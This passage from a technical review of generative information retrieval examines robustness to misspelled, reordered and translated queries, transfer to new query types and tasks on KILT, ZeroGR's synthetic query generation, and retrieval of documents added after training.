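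Liu and colleagues conclude that generative models do particularly badly on misspellings and changed word order. They suggest this is because the models generate docids token by token from the query, so flaws in the query affect every step. The FEVER results only partly support this conclusion. Both generative models lose a larger share of their performance than DPR on these two changes, but they also do so on the other two, and the gap is widest for replaced words. On Natural Questions, DPR loses a larger share than either generative model on all four changes. If token-by-token generation were the main cause, the same pattern should appear on both datasets.

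The queries may explain the difference. A claim in FEVER usually names its subject, and that name is often the title of the right page. A generative model that writes titles can do very well by copying the name, and one wrong letter or a misplaced surname removes this advantage. Questions in Natural Questions less often contain the title of the page that answers them. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

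On FEVER, the generative models BART and CorpusBrain start 29.5 and 31.3 points above BM25, but misspelling the queries puts them 11.1 and 5.8 points below it. On Natural Questions, CorpusBrain still has the highest score after every change.

### Planning ahead: a bonus for promising prefixes

If pruning causes some of these losses, better information about which documents each prefix can lead to should reduce them. Zeng and colleagues' method, Planning Ahead in Generative Retrieval (PAG), estimates a score for every document before the step-by-step search begins.

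Each document has two docids in PAG. One is an ordinary sequence of eight codes from residual quantisation. The other is an unordered set of 64 word pieces that characterise the text. The model reads the query once and gives every word piece $t$ in its vocabulary a weight $h_q[t]$. The planning score of document $d$ is the sum of the weights of its own word pieces:

$$s_{\text{plan}}(q, d) = \sum_{j=1}^{64} h_q[t_{d,j}].$$

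Because the order of the pieces does not matter, this takes a single pass through the network. The 1,000 documents with the highest planning scores form the set $D$. During beam search over the eight codes, each prefix $p$ then gets a bonus equal to the planning score of the best document in $D$ whose docid begins with $p$:

$$s'(p) = s(p) + \max_{d \in D,\ d \text{ begins with } p} s_{\text{plan}}(q, d),$$

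where $s(p)$ is the ordinary score. If no document in $D$ begins with $p$, the bonus is zero. The search keeps the prefixes with the highest $s'$.

In the example above, the logarithms of the first-token probabilities are −0.69 for A, −1.20 for B and −1.61 for C. Suppose the best planning scores under the three tokens are 1.0, 0.8 and 1.8. Adding these gives 0.31, −0.40 and 0.19, so the search keeps C and can reach its document. (PAG's own scores are not log-probabilities, but it adds them in the same way.) If the planner leaves that document out of $D$, C gets no bonus and the search drops it as before.

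The maximum in the formula matters because it scores a prefix by its best document, whereas an ordinary prefix probability sums over all the documents under that prefix. Wu and colleagues point out that scoring every prefix by its best completion would keep the best documents in the beam. PAG approximates this scoring, and Zeng and colleagues found that the maximum worked better than the mean or the minimum.

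PAG reached an MRR@10 of 0.385 on MS MARCO's development queries with a beam of 100, while RIPOR reached 0.333 with a beam of 1,000. MRR@10 is the average across queries of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none is in the top ten. Mekonnen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Decoding?*, reran the published PAG model and got 0.386. Without the bonus it scored 0.350, and ranking by planning scores alone gave 0.303. Less pruning may not explain the whole gain, because the bonus is also part of a complete docid's final score and so affects the ranking.

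### What misspellings do to the plan

Mekonnen and colleagues then altered the queries and measured the resulting change in the plan, which they call plan drift. They used five kinds of alteration: misspelling, synonyms, paraphrase, reordering, and one called naturality, which in the KILT study meant removing stop words. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

Two measures compare the plan for the original query with the plan for the altered one. Candidate overlap is the share of the top 100 planned documents that both plans contain. Token overlap is the number of word pieces in both top-100 lists divided by the number in at least one. The two scales differ. If two lists share 52 of their 100 word pieces, they contain 148 different pieces in total, so their token overlap is 0.35 rather than 0.52.

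A third test, the plan swap, isolates the effect of the plan. The model searches with the altered query twice, once using that query's own plan and once using the plan from the original query. Everything else stays the same, so any improvement in the second run comes from the better plan.

The table gives results on the 43 queries of TREC Deep Learning 2019, a test set with detailed relevance judgements. NDCG@10 compares the top ten results with the best possible ordering, with 1 for a perfect ranking.

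| Change | Loss in NDCG@10 | Candidate overlap | Token overlap | Restored by the original plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 0.217 | 0.374 | 0.352 | 0.058 |
| Synonyms | 0.143 | 0.439 | 0.422 | 0.026 |
| Paraphrase | 0.073 | 0.625 | 0.551 | 0.016 |
| Naturality | 0.043 | 0.738 | 0.636 | about 0 |
| Reordering | 0.014 | 0.801 | 0.683 | 0.004 |

The original queries score 0.669 in this experiment, and misspelling them lowers the score by about 32%. The same paper reports 0.703 for the same model and queries in its reproduction test, so a loss calculated from that figure would be too large. Misspelling also lowers the score on the 2020 queries by 0.161, from a baseline of 0.621, and MRR@10 on the MS MARCO development queries by 0.147, from a baseline of 0.362.

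With the original plan swapped back in, the model recovers only 0.058 of the 0.217 it loses to misspelling, or 27%. It recovers 11% of the loss on the 2020 queries and 10% on the development queries. Most of the loss must therefore arise in the step-by-step search, which still uses the misspelled query, even though changes that disturb the plan more also cause larger losses.

A comparison with the planner's own ranking supports the same conclusion. Ranking by planning scores alone gives 0.643 on the original 2019 queries, but combining this good plan with a search based on the misspelled query gives only about 0.51. The search seems to pull the ranking away from documents that the plan had placed correctly.

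Mekonnen and colleagues suggest that part of the cause is how the model splits words. A common word may be a single piece in the model's vocabulary, while a misspelled version breaks into several rare pieces that carry little of its meaning. This would affect both the planner and the search, which fits the plan-swap result, but they did not test this explanation directly.

About a tenth of the misspelled development queries kept at most one or two of their 100 original candidates, far fewer than the average. The researchers define plan collapse as candidate overlap below the 10th percentile for that kind of change and test set, combined with a drop of at least 0.05 in the planner's own score. On the 2020 queries, the overlap threshold is 0.063 for misspelling and 0.617 for reordering, so a reordered query can count as collapsed while it still shares 60 of its 100 candidates.

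This definition makes the collapse rates hard to compare. About a tenth of the queries fall below the candidate threshold in every condition, and a few more can qualify through low token overlap, so the rate tends to stay close to or below 10% however harmful the change is. On the 2020 queries, the reported rates are 9.6% for misspelling and 10.0% for reordering, although misspelling reduces accuracy more than ten times as much. The TREC sets are also very small, so the highest rate on the 2019 queries, 11.6%, corresponds to only five queries. A fixed threshold for all conditions would be more informative.

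### The disagreement over word order

In the KILT study, swapping two words lowered the trained models' scores by between 33% and 72%. In the later experiments, reordering words lowered PAG's score by about 2% on the TREC queries and 3% on the development queries. Mekonnen and colleagues also tested RIPOR and four dense retrievers, and none of them lost as much as 10% from reordering.

Left-to-right generation cannot explain the large losses in the KILT study, because DPR generates nothing and still lost 42% and 58%. For the same reason, the type of docid cannot fully explain them, although BART and CorpusBrain generate titles while PAG generates codes.

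Some of the gap comes from the difference between the measures. Most KILT queries have one relevant page, so when that page drops from first to second place, the query's score falls to zero under R-precision but only by half under MRR@10. Most of the gap remains unexplained, because losing more than half of the correct first results would normally reduce MRR@10 by much more than 3%.

The queries probably explain part of the difference between the results. Swapping words in a FEVER claim can split a person's name or exchange subject and object, whereas many web searches are little more than a list of keywords. The earlier figures also warrant some caution, because the published table repeats DPR's word-order scores in the BM25 row, where they cannot be right. The later study used more models and several random versions of each query, so it is the better guide for web search. For claims about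 named people and places, the question remains open until someone tests the same models on both kinds of query.

In the later study, reordering the 2020 queries barely widens the gap between full PAG and its own planner. PAG scores 0.017 below the planner on the original queries and 0.020 below it after reordering. Mekonnen and colleagues take the 0.020 gap as evidence that the search is sensitive to changes in the query, which could make reordering look more harmful than it is.

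### Older and newer dense retrievers

Misspelled queries hurt both generative and dense retrievers. On the MS MARCO development queries, misspellings lowered MRR@10 by about 48% for RIPOR and 41% for PAG, both generative, and by 44% for the older dense retriever TAS-B. Three recent dense retrievers (Nomic-v2, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-8B) lost only about 18% to 26%. With synonyms, the recent models lost about 16% to 22%, while RIPOR and PAG typically lost 18% to 30%.

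The recent models also do better in absolute terms on misspelled queries. EmbeddingGemma has the lowest score of the three on the original queries, at 0.325, and a 26% loss would leave it with about 0.24. PAG scores higher than EmbeddingGemma on the original queries but falls to 0.215 on the misspelled ones.

The recent dense retrievers' advantage may come from their size or broader training, which a generative retriever could also have, so these results don't establish that dense retrieval is inherently more robust. TAS-B is also a dense retriever, and it is about as brittle as the generative models. The recent models differ from it in size, training and age. The comparison includes no generative retriever close in size to Qwen3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. PAG uses T5-base, a small language model by current standards.

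### Queries in another language

A query in another language shares even fewer words with the documents than a misspelled one. Mekonnen and colleagues tested this with Dutch, French, German and Chinese versions of the MS MARCO queries, while the passages, docids and trie stayed in English. They compared four approaches:

- *Direct use* gives the foreign query to the English model.
- *No plan* does the same but removes the planning bonus.
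- *Alignment* trains a copy of the model so that its word-piece weights for a foreign query match the original model's weights for the English version. It does not change the documents' codes or word pieces.
- *Translation* converts the query to English with M2M100, a translation model, and then uses PAG as normal.

The table gives MRR@10. The same queries in English score 0.362 or 0.386, depending on which of the paper's experiments supplies the baseline.

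| Language | Direct use | Alignment | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.090 | 0.107 | 0.230 |
| French | 0.097 | 0.156 | 0.221 |
| German | 0.102 | 0.151 | 0.224 |
| Chinese | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.160 |

Without the plan, scores fall to between 0.013 and 0.046, below direct use in every language, so even a poor plan is better than none. Chinese does worst, partly because the English model's vocabulary cannot represent many of the characters, so part of the query is lost before the search starts.

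Translation is clearly the best of the four, and it requires no change to the index. But it recovers only about 60% of the English score for the three European languages and just over 40% for Chinese. The test may also overstate how well translation would work in real use, because the foreign queries are machine translations of the English ones. Queries written by Dutch or Chinese speakers could be harder to convert into the wording the model was trained on.

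The overlap measures explain these results only partly. Translating the Dutch queries into English raises their candidate overlap with the original English queries from 0.170 to 0.563, and their scores rise too. But English paraphrases of these queries score 0.300, compared with 0.230 for the translated Dutch queries, with almost the same candidate overlap (0.573). Alignment raised the French score from 0.097 to 0.156 while candidate overlap stayed at 0.176. As in the plan swap, scores depend heavily on how the step-by-step search handles the query, which candidate overlap does not measure.

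### Training on misspelled queries

A spelling corrector could fix misspelled queries before they reach the retriever, just as a translator can handle queries in another language. Mekonnen and colleagues did not test a spelling corrector. The other option is to include misspelled queries in training, but the published methods for this appear to be designed for dense retrieval.

The simplest way to train on misspelled queries is to add a typing error to each training query with a probability of 50%, as *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes. *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (2023) generates several misspelled versions of every query by inserting, deleting, substituting and swapping characters. A model may learn to handle only the kinds of error it has seen, so *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against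 Misspellings* (2022) adds errors that people commonly make, such as hitting a neighbouring key, and draws others from a dictionary of frequent misspellings.

Tests with real errors are rare and small. *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (2024) uses DL-Typo, which contains 60 real queries with typing errors and manual corrections. The KILT and PAG experiments put an artificial error in every query. Their results show how much an error reduces retrieval quality when it occurs, but the loss in a live system also depends on how often users make mistakes and which words they get wrong.

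These methods could also be used in generative retrieval. A developer could pair each misspelled query with the docid of the correctly spelled one and keep the usual training objective. For a system like PAG, the plan swap suggests that this training should cover the step-by-step search as well as the planner, because a perfect plan alone would fail to recover roughly three quarters or more of the performance lost to misspellings.

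## New query types and new tasks in generative retrieval

A misspelled query has the same meaning as the correctly spelled one. The shift is larger when people ask a new type of question, or when a retriever trained on questions has to find evidence for claims. A generative retriever can then fail even on clearly written queries, because part of what it learned in training no longer applies.

### What a model learns besides relevance

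A model trained on pairs of queries and docids learns which documents are relevant, but it also learns the typical form of a query, such as a full question or a few keywords, and how specific the right page usually is. For example, either the page on the Declaration or the page on Thomas Jefferson could answer "Who wrote most of the declaration of independence", and the model learns from the training labels which kind of page to return.

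A generative retrieval model also learns which documents tend to be answers. The usual training objective fits $P(d \mid q)$, which depends partly on $P(d)$, the share of training queries that document $d$ answers. For example, a model trained when most people searching for "mercury" wanted the element would still rank the element's page first even once most wanted the planet.

DPR should depend less on these shares, because the wrong pages used in its training are mostly the right pages for other queries. A page that is often a right answer is therefore also often used as a wrong one, and in theory the two effects largely cancel.

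### New types of question

Liu and colleagues tested new query types with three question-answering datasets from KILT. Natural Questions contains web searches, TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from two pages. The table gives R-precision in percent.

| Model | Trained on | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | No training | 25.8 | 44.0 | 29.4 |
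| DPR | Natural Questions | 53.9 | 23.1 | 29.2 |
| | HotpotQA | 41.2 | 26.1 | 26.3 |
| | TriviaQA | 42.3 | 21.8 | 42.8 |
| BART | Natural Questions | 48.9 | 36.4 | 50.7 |
| | HotpotQA | 18.8 | 41.6 | 46.8 |
| | TriviaQA | 26.5 | 35.2 | 64.4 |
| CorpusBrain | Natural Questions | 57.6 | 47.0 | 52.7 |
| | HotpotQA | 33.4 | 50.7 | 48.6 |
| | TriviaQA | 32.9 | 44.7 | 70.9 |

The largest drop is BART's when it is trained on HotpotQA and tested on Natural Questions. It scores 18.8, which is below BM25, compared with 48.9 when trained on Natural Questions. CorpusBrain's score drops 42% in the same setting, and DPR's only 24%.

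In the other direction, from Natural Questions to HotpotQA, BART loses 12.5%, DPR 11.5% and CorpusBrain 7%. In absolute terms, BART loses 5 points in this direction and 30 from HotpotQA to Natural Questions. A likely reason is that HotpotQA questions share more words with the pages that answer them, since BM25 scores 44.0 on HotpotQA and 25.8 on Natural Questions. A model trained on HotpotQA can often succeed by copying a name from the question as the title, but this fails when a web search describes something without naming it. A model trained on web searches has had to learn to produce a title from a description, which still helps when the name is present. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

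The figures support their conclusion that generative models generalise worse than dense ones to web searches. On TriviaQA, however, DPR loses 32% and 39%, more than either generative model after the same training. The cancelling of document shares in DPR's training therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### New tasks

To test models on unseen tasks, Liu and colleagues combined the KILT datasets for each task and trained a model on one task at a time. Each cell below gives the R-precision of DPR, BART and CorpusBrain, in that order. Cells in bold have the same training and test task.

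| Trained on | Dialogue | Entity linking | Fact checking | Question answering | Slot filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | **25.5 / 49.7 / 58.0** | 0.7 / 8.6 / 6.9 | 48.2 / 71.8 / 74.1 | 25.1 / 40.2 / 49.3 | 10.3 / 69.2 / 77.7 |
| Entity linking | 13.6 / 21.5 / 33.0 | **2.1 / 90.1 / 90.7** | 46.8 / 68.6 / 68.6 | 15.9 / 24.6 / 38.4 | 13.6 / 77.4 / 62.7 |
| Fact checking | 24.0 / 48.1 / 46.8 | 0.8 / 10.0 / 9.3 | **52.9 / 79.6 / 81.4** | 22.3 / 41.5 / 48.9 | 15.2 / 81.1 / 82.2 |
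| Question answering | 22.5 / 45.0 / 46.3 | 0.6 / 9.8 / 8.1 | 50.8 / 76.4 / 79.2 | **35.9 / 59.0 / 60.7** | 12.1 / 77.6 / 78.7 |
| Slot filling | 10.0 / 17.1 / 25.3 | 0.2 / 3.7 / 4.9 | 45.4 / 65.6 / 68.1 | 20.2 / 36.3 / 43.7 | **19.3 / 83.9 / 84.3** |
| BM25, no training | 27.5 | 3.5 | 50.1 | 34.6 | 61.9 |

BART still scores above BM25 in 17 of the 20 transfers to a new task, and CorpusBrain does in 19. DPR does so in only one, although it also scores below BM25 on three of the tasks it was trained for.

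Performance on a new task depends heavily on the training task. BART scores 48.1 on dialogue after training on fact checking, almost as high as after training on dialogue itself, but only 17.1 after training on slot filling. The amount of training data doesn't explain the gap, because slot filling has about 2.4 million examples and fact checking about 105,000.

Training on any other task does not transfer to entity linking, where the generative models score between 3.7 and 10.0. A model that has never seen the markers around a name has not learned to treat that name differently from the rest of the passage, which can be hundreds of words long. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *CorpusBrain* that such a model easily writes the same title for different names in a text.

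CorpusBrain's results support the view that the format is the obstacle, since the model could apply the markers to new texts once it had learned what they mean. Without fine-tuning, it scored 0.5 and 6.1 on two entity-linking datasets that have no training examples of their own. After training on all the KILT tasks together, including a different entity-linking dataset, it scored 72.3 and 66.2 on the same two.

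Models trained on other tasks can do well on slot filling because a query consists of an entity and a relation, such as a person and "place of birth", and the right page is usually the entity's own. BM25 also gets its highest score on this task. BART scores about 7 without any fine-tuning and 81.1 after fine-tuning on fact-checking examples alone. Those examples teach it to answer with a page title, which seems to be most of what it needs to learn for slot filling.

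### CorpusBrain: pretraining on the collection's own text

CorpusBrain starts from BART and adds training on pseudo-queries, which are artificial queries that a program derives from the documents. For each Wikipedia page, Chen and colleagues created 18 pairs of a pseudo-query and a title, using three tasks:

- *Inner sentence selection* uses 12 sentences from the page, the first two and up to ten random ones. The model has to write the page's title.
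- *Lead paragraph selection* does the same with the first three paragraphs, because some tasks have long inputs.
- *Hyperlink identifier prediction* takes three links on the page. The input is the sentence that contains the link plus its two neighbours, and the output is the title of the page the link leads to.

In the sentence and paragraph tasks, 30% of cases also include one to four linked pages in the output, so that the model learns to return several documents for one query.

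Chen and colleagues also pretrained a model on each task alone, again with 18 pairs per page. Without fine-tuning, the average score across KILT's eleven datasets was 32.6 for the sentence task, 30.0 for the paragraph task and 28.4 for the link task. A model pretrained on all three tasks averaged 36.0, and BART without this pretraining averaged 2.6.

Liu and colleagues report that CorpusBrain has a smaller relative drop than BART in 13 of the 20 task transfers. By R-precision, CorpusBrain scores higher in 14, ties in one and scores lower in five, three of them on entity linking. The largest gap among these five is in the transfer from entity linking to slot filling, where CorpusBrain scores 62.7 and BART 77.4.

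A comparison with CorpusBrain's scores before fine-tuning shows how much of its robustness comes from pretraining. The first row below averages Chen and colleagues' scores for individual datasets, weighted by the number of test queries. The other rows come from Liu and colleagues.

| CorpusBrain's fine-tuning | Dialogue | Entity linking | Fact checking | Question answering | Slot filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
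| None | 26.2 | 5.4 | 71.7 | 40.9 | 78.6 |
| Worst other task | 25.3 | 4.9 | 68.1 | 38.4 | 62.7 |
| Best other task | 46.8 | 9.3 | 79.2 | 49.3 | 82.2 |
| Same task | 58.0 | 90.7 | 81.4 | 60.7 | 84.3 |

In seven of the 20 transfers, the model does worse after fine-tuning on another task than with no fine-tuning. Six of these involve training on entity linking or slot filling, which have unusual inputs. Some of the differences are under one point and could be noise, but the 16-point loss on slot filling after training on entity linking is not. A developer with no examples of the new task may therefore do better to use the pretrained model than to fine-tune it on a task with unusual inputs.

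CorpusBrain's pretraining helps less with questions than with claims. Without fine-tuning, it scores 27.9 on Natural Questions, only two points above BM25. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because their pseudo-queries are mostly statements.

### Generating queries for the new task

If copied sentences are the wrong kind of query, a language model can write better ones. It reads a document and writes questions that the document answers, and the retriever trains on each question paired with the document's docid. But many tasks don't use questions. *Disentangling Questions from Query Generation for Task-Adaptive Retrieval* (2024), a work on dense retrieval, criticises earlier methods for asking the generator for a "query" or a "question" whatever the task. It instead gives the generator a description of the intended kind of search. Its test tasks, which include finding arguments and predicting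 which papers an article cites, come from *BEIR* (2021), a benchmark across several subject areas for retrieval without training on the target task.

*ZEROGR* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to generative retrieval. It needs the new document collection and a written instruction describing the task, but no real queries from that task. It uses three trained models and a new search method.

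A docid generator with one billion parameters reads a document, which can be a table or a piece of code, and writes a docid of six to eight keywords with the most important first, such as "rna folding computational methods thermodynamic optimization". It learned to do this from examples written by a larger model such as GPT-4o. When docids are eight words long, only 0.45% of documents share one with another document.

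A query generator of the same size takes a document and the task instruction and writes several different queries. Sun and colleagues trained it on OpenInstIR, their collection of 69 retrieval tasks with about 41 million query-document pairs.

The retriever then learns, with the usual training objective, to produce each docid from the instruction and each query generated for that document.

ZeroGR creates synthetic training data for each new task and trains a separate retriever on it, rather than making one trained model robust to new tasks. Sun and colleagues estimate that this takes 1.8 hours for 100,000 documents on one A100 graphics processor, compared with eight minutes to index the same documents with a dense retriever of equal size.

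At search time, ZeroGR replaces beam search with reverse-annealed sampling. It draws one complete docid at a time, removes it from the trie and starts again from the root. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less probable token, and it rises with each docid:

$$t_i = T_{\max}\cdot\frac{\sigma(k(i/K-m))-\sigma(-km)}{\sigma(k(1-m))-\sigma(-km)}, \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

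where $t_i$ is the temperature for the $i$-th docid, $K$ is the number of docids to draw, $k$ sets how steep the rise is and $m$ where its midpoint lies. With the default values in the published code, $k=10$ and $m=0.5$, the tenth of 100 docids gets about 1% of the maximum temperature, the 50th gets half and the 90th gets 99%. The first results are therefore close to the model's best guesses, and later ones come from a wider range of documents. A prefix that beam search would have dropped for good remains available for a later draw.

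### Results on BEIR and MAIR

Sun and colleagues tested ZeroGR on 11 BEIR tasks and on 38 tasks from MAIR, a broader benchmark in which every task has a written instruction. The MAIR scores are the percentage of queries with a relevant document ranked first, and the BEIR scores are NDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100. The middle column averages the published scores for the 24 MAIR tasks that Sun and colleagues list as absent from ZeroGR's training data.

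| Model | MAIR, 38 tasks | MAIR, 24 new tasks | BEIR, 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 36.1 | 35.8 | 42.4 |
| BGE-Large (dense, 0.3 billion parameters) | 39.4 | 37.3 | 51.8 |
| OpenAI's small embedding model (dense) | 40.6 | 38.4 | 54.2 |
| GTE-Qwen2 (dense, 1.5 billion) | 44.4 | 39.1 | not reported |
| E5-Mistral (dense, 7 billion) | 46.8 | 43.8 | 55.7 |
| GritLM (dense, 7 billion) | 47.0 | 42.6 | 45.0 |
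| ZeroGR (generative, 3 billion) | 41.1 | 39.7 | 48.1 |

On the new MAIR tasks, ZeroGR beats BM25 by about four points and roughly matches the dense models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the 7-billion-parameter models do better. On BEIR, it trails most of the dense models it is compared with. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to overlap between those models' training data and BEIR. But ZeroGR has a similar advantage, because eight of the 11 BEIR tasks also appear in the list of OpenInstIR datasets. On the other three, it averages 44.8, slightly below BM25's 46.0.

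On six BEIR tasks, ZeroGR averages 44.9, compared with 41.1 for GENRET and 23.0 for GENRE, two earlier generative retrievers. Those two models have only 220 million parameters, so some of ZeroGR's lead may come from size. TIGER, which uses learned numeric codes, averages 31.0. It is a closer comparison because Sun and colleagues ran it with a Llama model of the same size and with OpenInstIR data.

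### Which parts of ZeroGR help

Sun and colleagues varied only the type of docid and measured how often the first result was relevant on 13 development tasks. Keyword docids reached 27.6%, learned numeric codes 24.8%, summaries 20.6% and random strings 16.8%. Using the document's first paragraph as the docid did worst, at 12.2%, so making a docid from ordinary text doesn't guarantee good results. Putting the most informative words first helps, because the model chooses among the most branches of the trie at the first step.

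They compared search methods on six tasks:

| Search method | First result relevant | NDCG@10 | Relevant documents in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse annealing | 45.7 | 52.5 | 82.4 |
| Always the most probable token | 45.7 | 50.7 | 73.8 |
| Sampling at a fixed setting | 42.0 | 51.7 | 82.8 |
| Beam search | 42.1 | 52.6 | 73.3 |

Reverse annealing finds many more relevant documents in the top 100 than beam search does, which matters if a later stage reorders the list. The two methods have practically the same quality in the top ten.

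Training on more tasks also improved retrieval. When the query and docid generators were trained only on MS MARCO, the first result was relevant for 25.2% of queries on the 13 development tasks. Adding question-answering datasets raised this to 25.5%, BEIR's training sets to 28.0%, and more data from another benchmark, MTEB, to 28.6%, the same as BM25. Only the full OpenInstIR collection beat BM25, at 31.3%.

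Sun and colleagues call these development tasks unseen, but seven of the 13, including SciFact and FiQA, are in their list of training datasets. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on the same tasks. The amount of data also grew with the number of tasks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more tasks from that of more data.

Sun and colleagues replaced TIGER's queries from doc2query, an older generator, with queries from their own, and the average score across 25 tasks rose from 17.0 to 23.4. Eighteen of the tasks have names that match entries on the new generator's training list, and their scores rose by 9.4 points on average. Scores on the other seven fell by 1.4 points on average. Individual results ranged from a gain of 30 points on summaries of US bills to a loss of 34.5 on NFCorpus, a medical collection that is on the training list. Seven small test sets are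 weak evidence, but they suggest that the generator helps most with the kinds of query it was trained on.

Generating more queries per document also improves accuracy. On five development tasks, ZeroGR matched BM25 with eight queries per document and passed it with 16. Accuracy also rose as the retriever grew from 0.5 billion to 3 billion parameters.

### Larger and newer models

All the KILT losses were measured on models from 2022 or earlier. BART and CorpusBrain have 406 million parameters each, so the losses may differ in size for current models. ZeroGR has 3 billion parameters, which is still small for a language model, and Sun and colleagues did not test it on collections of more than a million documents.

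Cai and Wang (2025), in *Exploring Training and Inference Scaling Laws in Generative Retrieval*, found that LLaMA models consistently outperform T5 models as generative retrievers, and that more computation at search time helps considerably. However, a model that is more accurate on familiar data can still lose a larger share of its score under a shift, as CorpusBrain does compared with BART in seven of the 20 task transfers.

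Another option is to skip retrieval training. *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?* (2025) tests a 14-billion-parameter model given only a prompt and a trie of text docids. Its three scores on Natural Questions ranged from 18.1 to 33.3, and they improved when the model wrote brief reasoning before the docid. Such a model never trains on a query set, so it can't pick up that set's conventions, but its accuracy so far is modest.

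## Documents added after training

An operator can add a document to a dense retriever without any training, because the existing encoder turns the text into a vector that goes into the index. Adding a docid to a generative retriever's trie is just as quick, but the model has never learned when to generate it, and training has raised the probability of the older docids that compete with it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Editing for New Document Integration in Generative Information Retrieval*, investigated where in the network retrieval fails for new documents. They trained DSI on part of a Natural Questions collection and gave the remaining documents docids from the same clustering. Recall@10 was 86.2% for queries about the original documents and 17.3% for queries about the new ones. In a plot of the encoder's internal vectors, new documents lay close to old ones on related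 subjects, which suggests that the encoder handles them well. The decoder writes a docid of three elements, and a single wrong element leads to another document. It got each element right only 39% to 42% of the time for new documents, compared with 76% to 77% for the original ones.

### Missing new documents and forgetting old ones

A model can fail to find new documents or lose the ability to find old ones. This loss, called forgetting, usually comes from training the model to find the new documents. *Computed, not Memorized* therefore tests queries about old and new documents separately on the expanded collection.

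Mekonnen, Tang and de Rijke (2026), in *A Parametric Memory Head for Continual Generative Retrieval*, measured the causes one at a time. They trained a model on half of a collection and held back the rest in five equal batches. They then added all the remaining docids to the trie without changing the weights, which roughly doubled the trie's size. Competition from the new docids did little harm to retrieval of the original documents. Hit@10 for those documents, the share of queries with a relevant document in the top ten, fell by 0.7 to 3.0 percentage points.

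The frozen model rarely found the new documents, even when the trie contained only the new batch's docids. With product-quantised codes, average Hit@10 was 5.6% on MS MARCO and 9.0% on Natural Questions. Docids made from titles and web addresses reached 14.5% and 20.3%.

Training on each batch in turn made the new documents retrievable but caused severe forgetting. With codes as docids and all the weights updated, MRR@10 on the earlier sets fell by an average of 55.7 points on MS MARCO and 36.0 on Natural Questions, measured from just after the model had learned each set to the end of training. With title-and-address docids, the losses were 38.4 and 25.9 points.

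### Expansion on KILT

Liu and colleagues' corpus-expansion test starts with 60% of Wikipedia's pages and adds the other 40% later. Each cell below gives R-precision for queries about the original pages, then for queries about the new ones, with the relative change recomputed from these scores.

| Model | Dialogue | Entity linking | Fact checking | Question answering | Slot filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
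| BM25 | 26.0 / 20.5 (−21%) | 2.6 / 1.8 (−31%) | 46.5 / 37.8 (−19%) | 40.2 / 28.2 (−30%) | 55.7 / 46.7 (−16%) |
| DPR | 49.2 / 28.7 (−42%) | 2.3 / 1.6 (−30%) | 73.2 / 65.7 (−10%) | 46.5 / 41.8 (−10%) | 40.1 / 35.0 (−13%) |
| BART | 42.7 / 47.0 (+10%) | 63.0 / 57.2 (−9%) | 74.5 / 70.7 (−5%) | 22.7 / 20.9 (−8%) | 63.6 / 47.0 (−26%) |
| CorpusBrain | 36.4 / 15.1 (−59%) | 64.0 / 43.5 (−32%) | 78.8 / 56.7 (−28%) | 41.2 / 28.3 (−31%) | 81.2 / 74.7 (−8%) |

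Liu and colleagues write that both generative models do significantly better than dense retrievers such as DPR when the corpus expands, but their results support this more clearly for BART than for CorpusBrain. On new pages, BART scores higher than DPR in four of the five tasks. CorpusBrain scores lower than DPR on dialogue, fact checking and question answering, and its score drops by a larger proportion than DPR's on every task except slot filling. CorpusBrain's average on new pages is higher than DPR's (43.7 against 34.6), but most of that lead comes from entity linking, which DPR never learned. Without that task, the averages are 43.7 and 42.8.

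The published drop for BM25 on fact checking is 6.0%, but the drop calculated from the scores is 18.7%. A drop of 6.0% would fit a starting score of 40.2, which is BM25's score on question answering. The error matters because BM25's drop is a rough guide to how much harder the second set of queries is. On question answering, BM25 loses almost as large a share of its score as CorpusBrain does, so CorpusBrain's loss there may have little to do with its weights.

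The paper does not explain some other puzzling scores. BART improves on dialogue while the other three models get worse. BART also scores only 22.7 on questions about the original pages, compared with 59.0 when Liu and colleagues trained it on all the question-answering data. DPR's dialogue score is almost twice as high as in that earlier test.

Liu and colleagues suggest that generative models can handle added documents because the trie places new docids near related old ones, where beam search can reach them. This is plausible for page titles, since a new page's title consists of familiar words that often appear in the query, but less plausible for numeric codes.

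### Numeric and text docids over a growing collection

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Replication and Exploration of Generative Retrieval over Dynamic Corpora*, compared numeric and text docids. They trained each model on a random half of the documents, $D_0$, and then added five sets, $D_1$ to $D_5$, each 10% of the full collection, without further training. New documents got numeric codes from the original codebooks, or text docids from their titles, addresses and wording.

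Let $P_{o,i}$ be Hit@10 on queries about set $i$ after the operator has added set $o$. The replication measures forgetting and generalisation as

$$F_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{o=1}^{n}\max(P_{0,0}-P_{o,0},\,0), \qquad GA_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{o=1}^{n}P_{o,o}.$$

$F_n$ is the average loss on the original documents, and $GA_n$ is the average score on each new set just after it arrives. The table gives both in percent, along with the starting score $P_{0,0}$. DPR-HN is a version of DPR trained on more difficult wrong documents.

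| Model | Docid | NQ: start | NQ: $GA_5$ | NQ: $F_5$ | MS MARCO: start | MS MARCO: $GA_5$ | MS MARCO: $F_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | None | 64.7 | 58.6 | 5.1 | 65.3 | 61.8 | 2.6 |
| DPR-HN | None | 82.6 | 63.2 | 4.3 | 72.3 | 64.0 | 3.8 |
| DSI | Numeric | 71.8 | 20.9 | 1.5 | 60.5 | 18.4 | 1.0 |
| NCI | Numeric | 87.1 | 40.3 | 4.1 | 70.2 | 36.0 | 3.8 |
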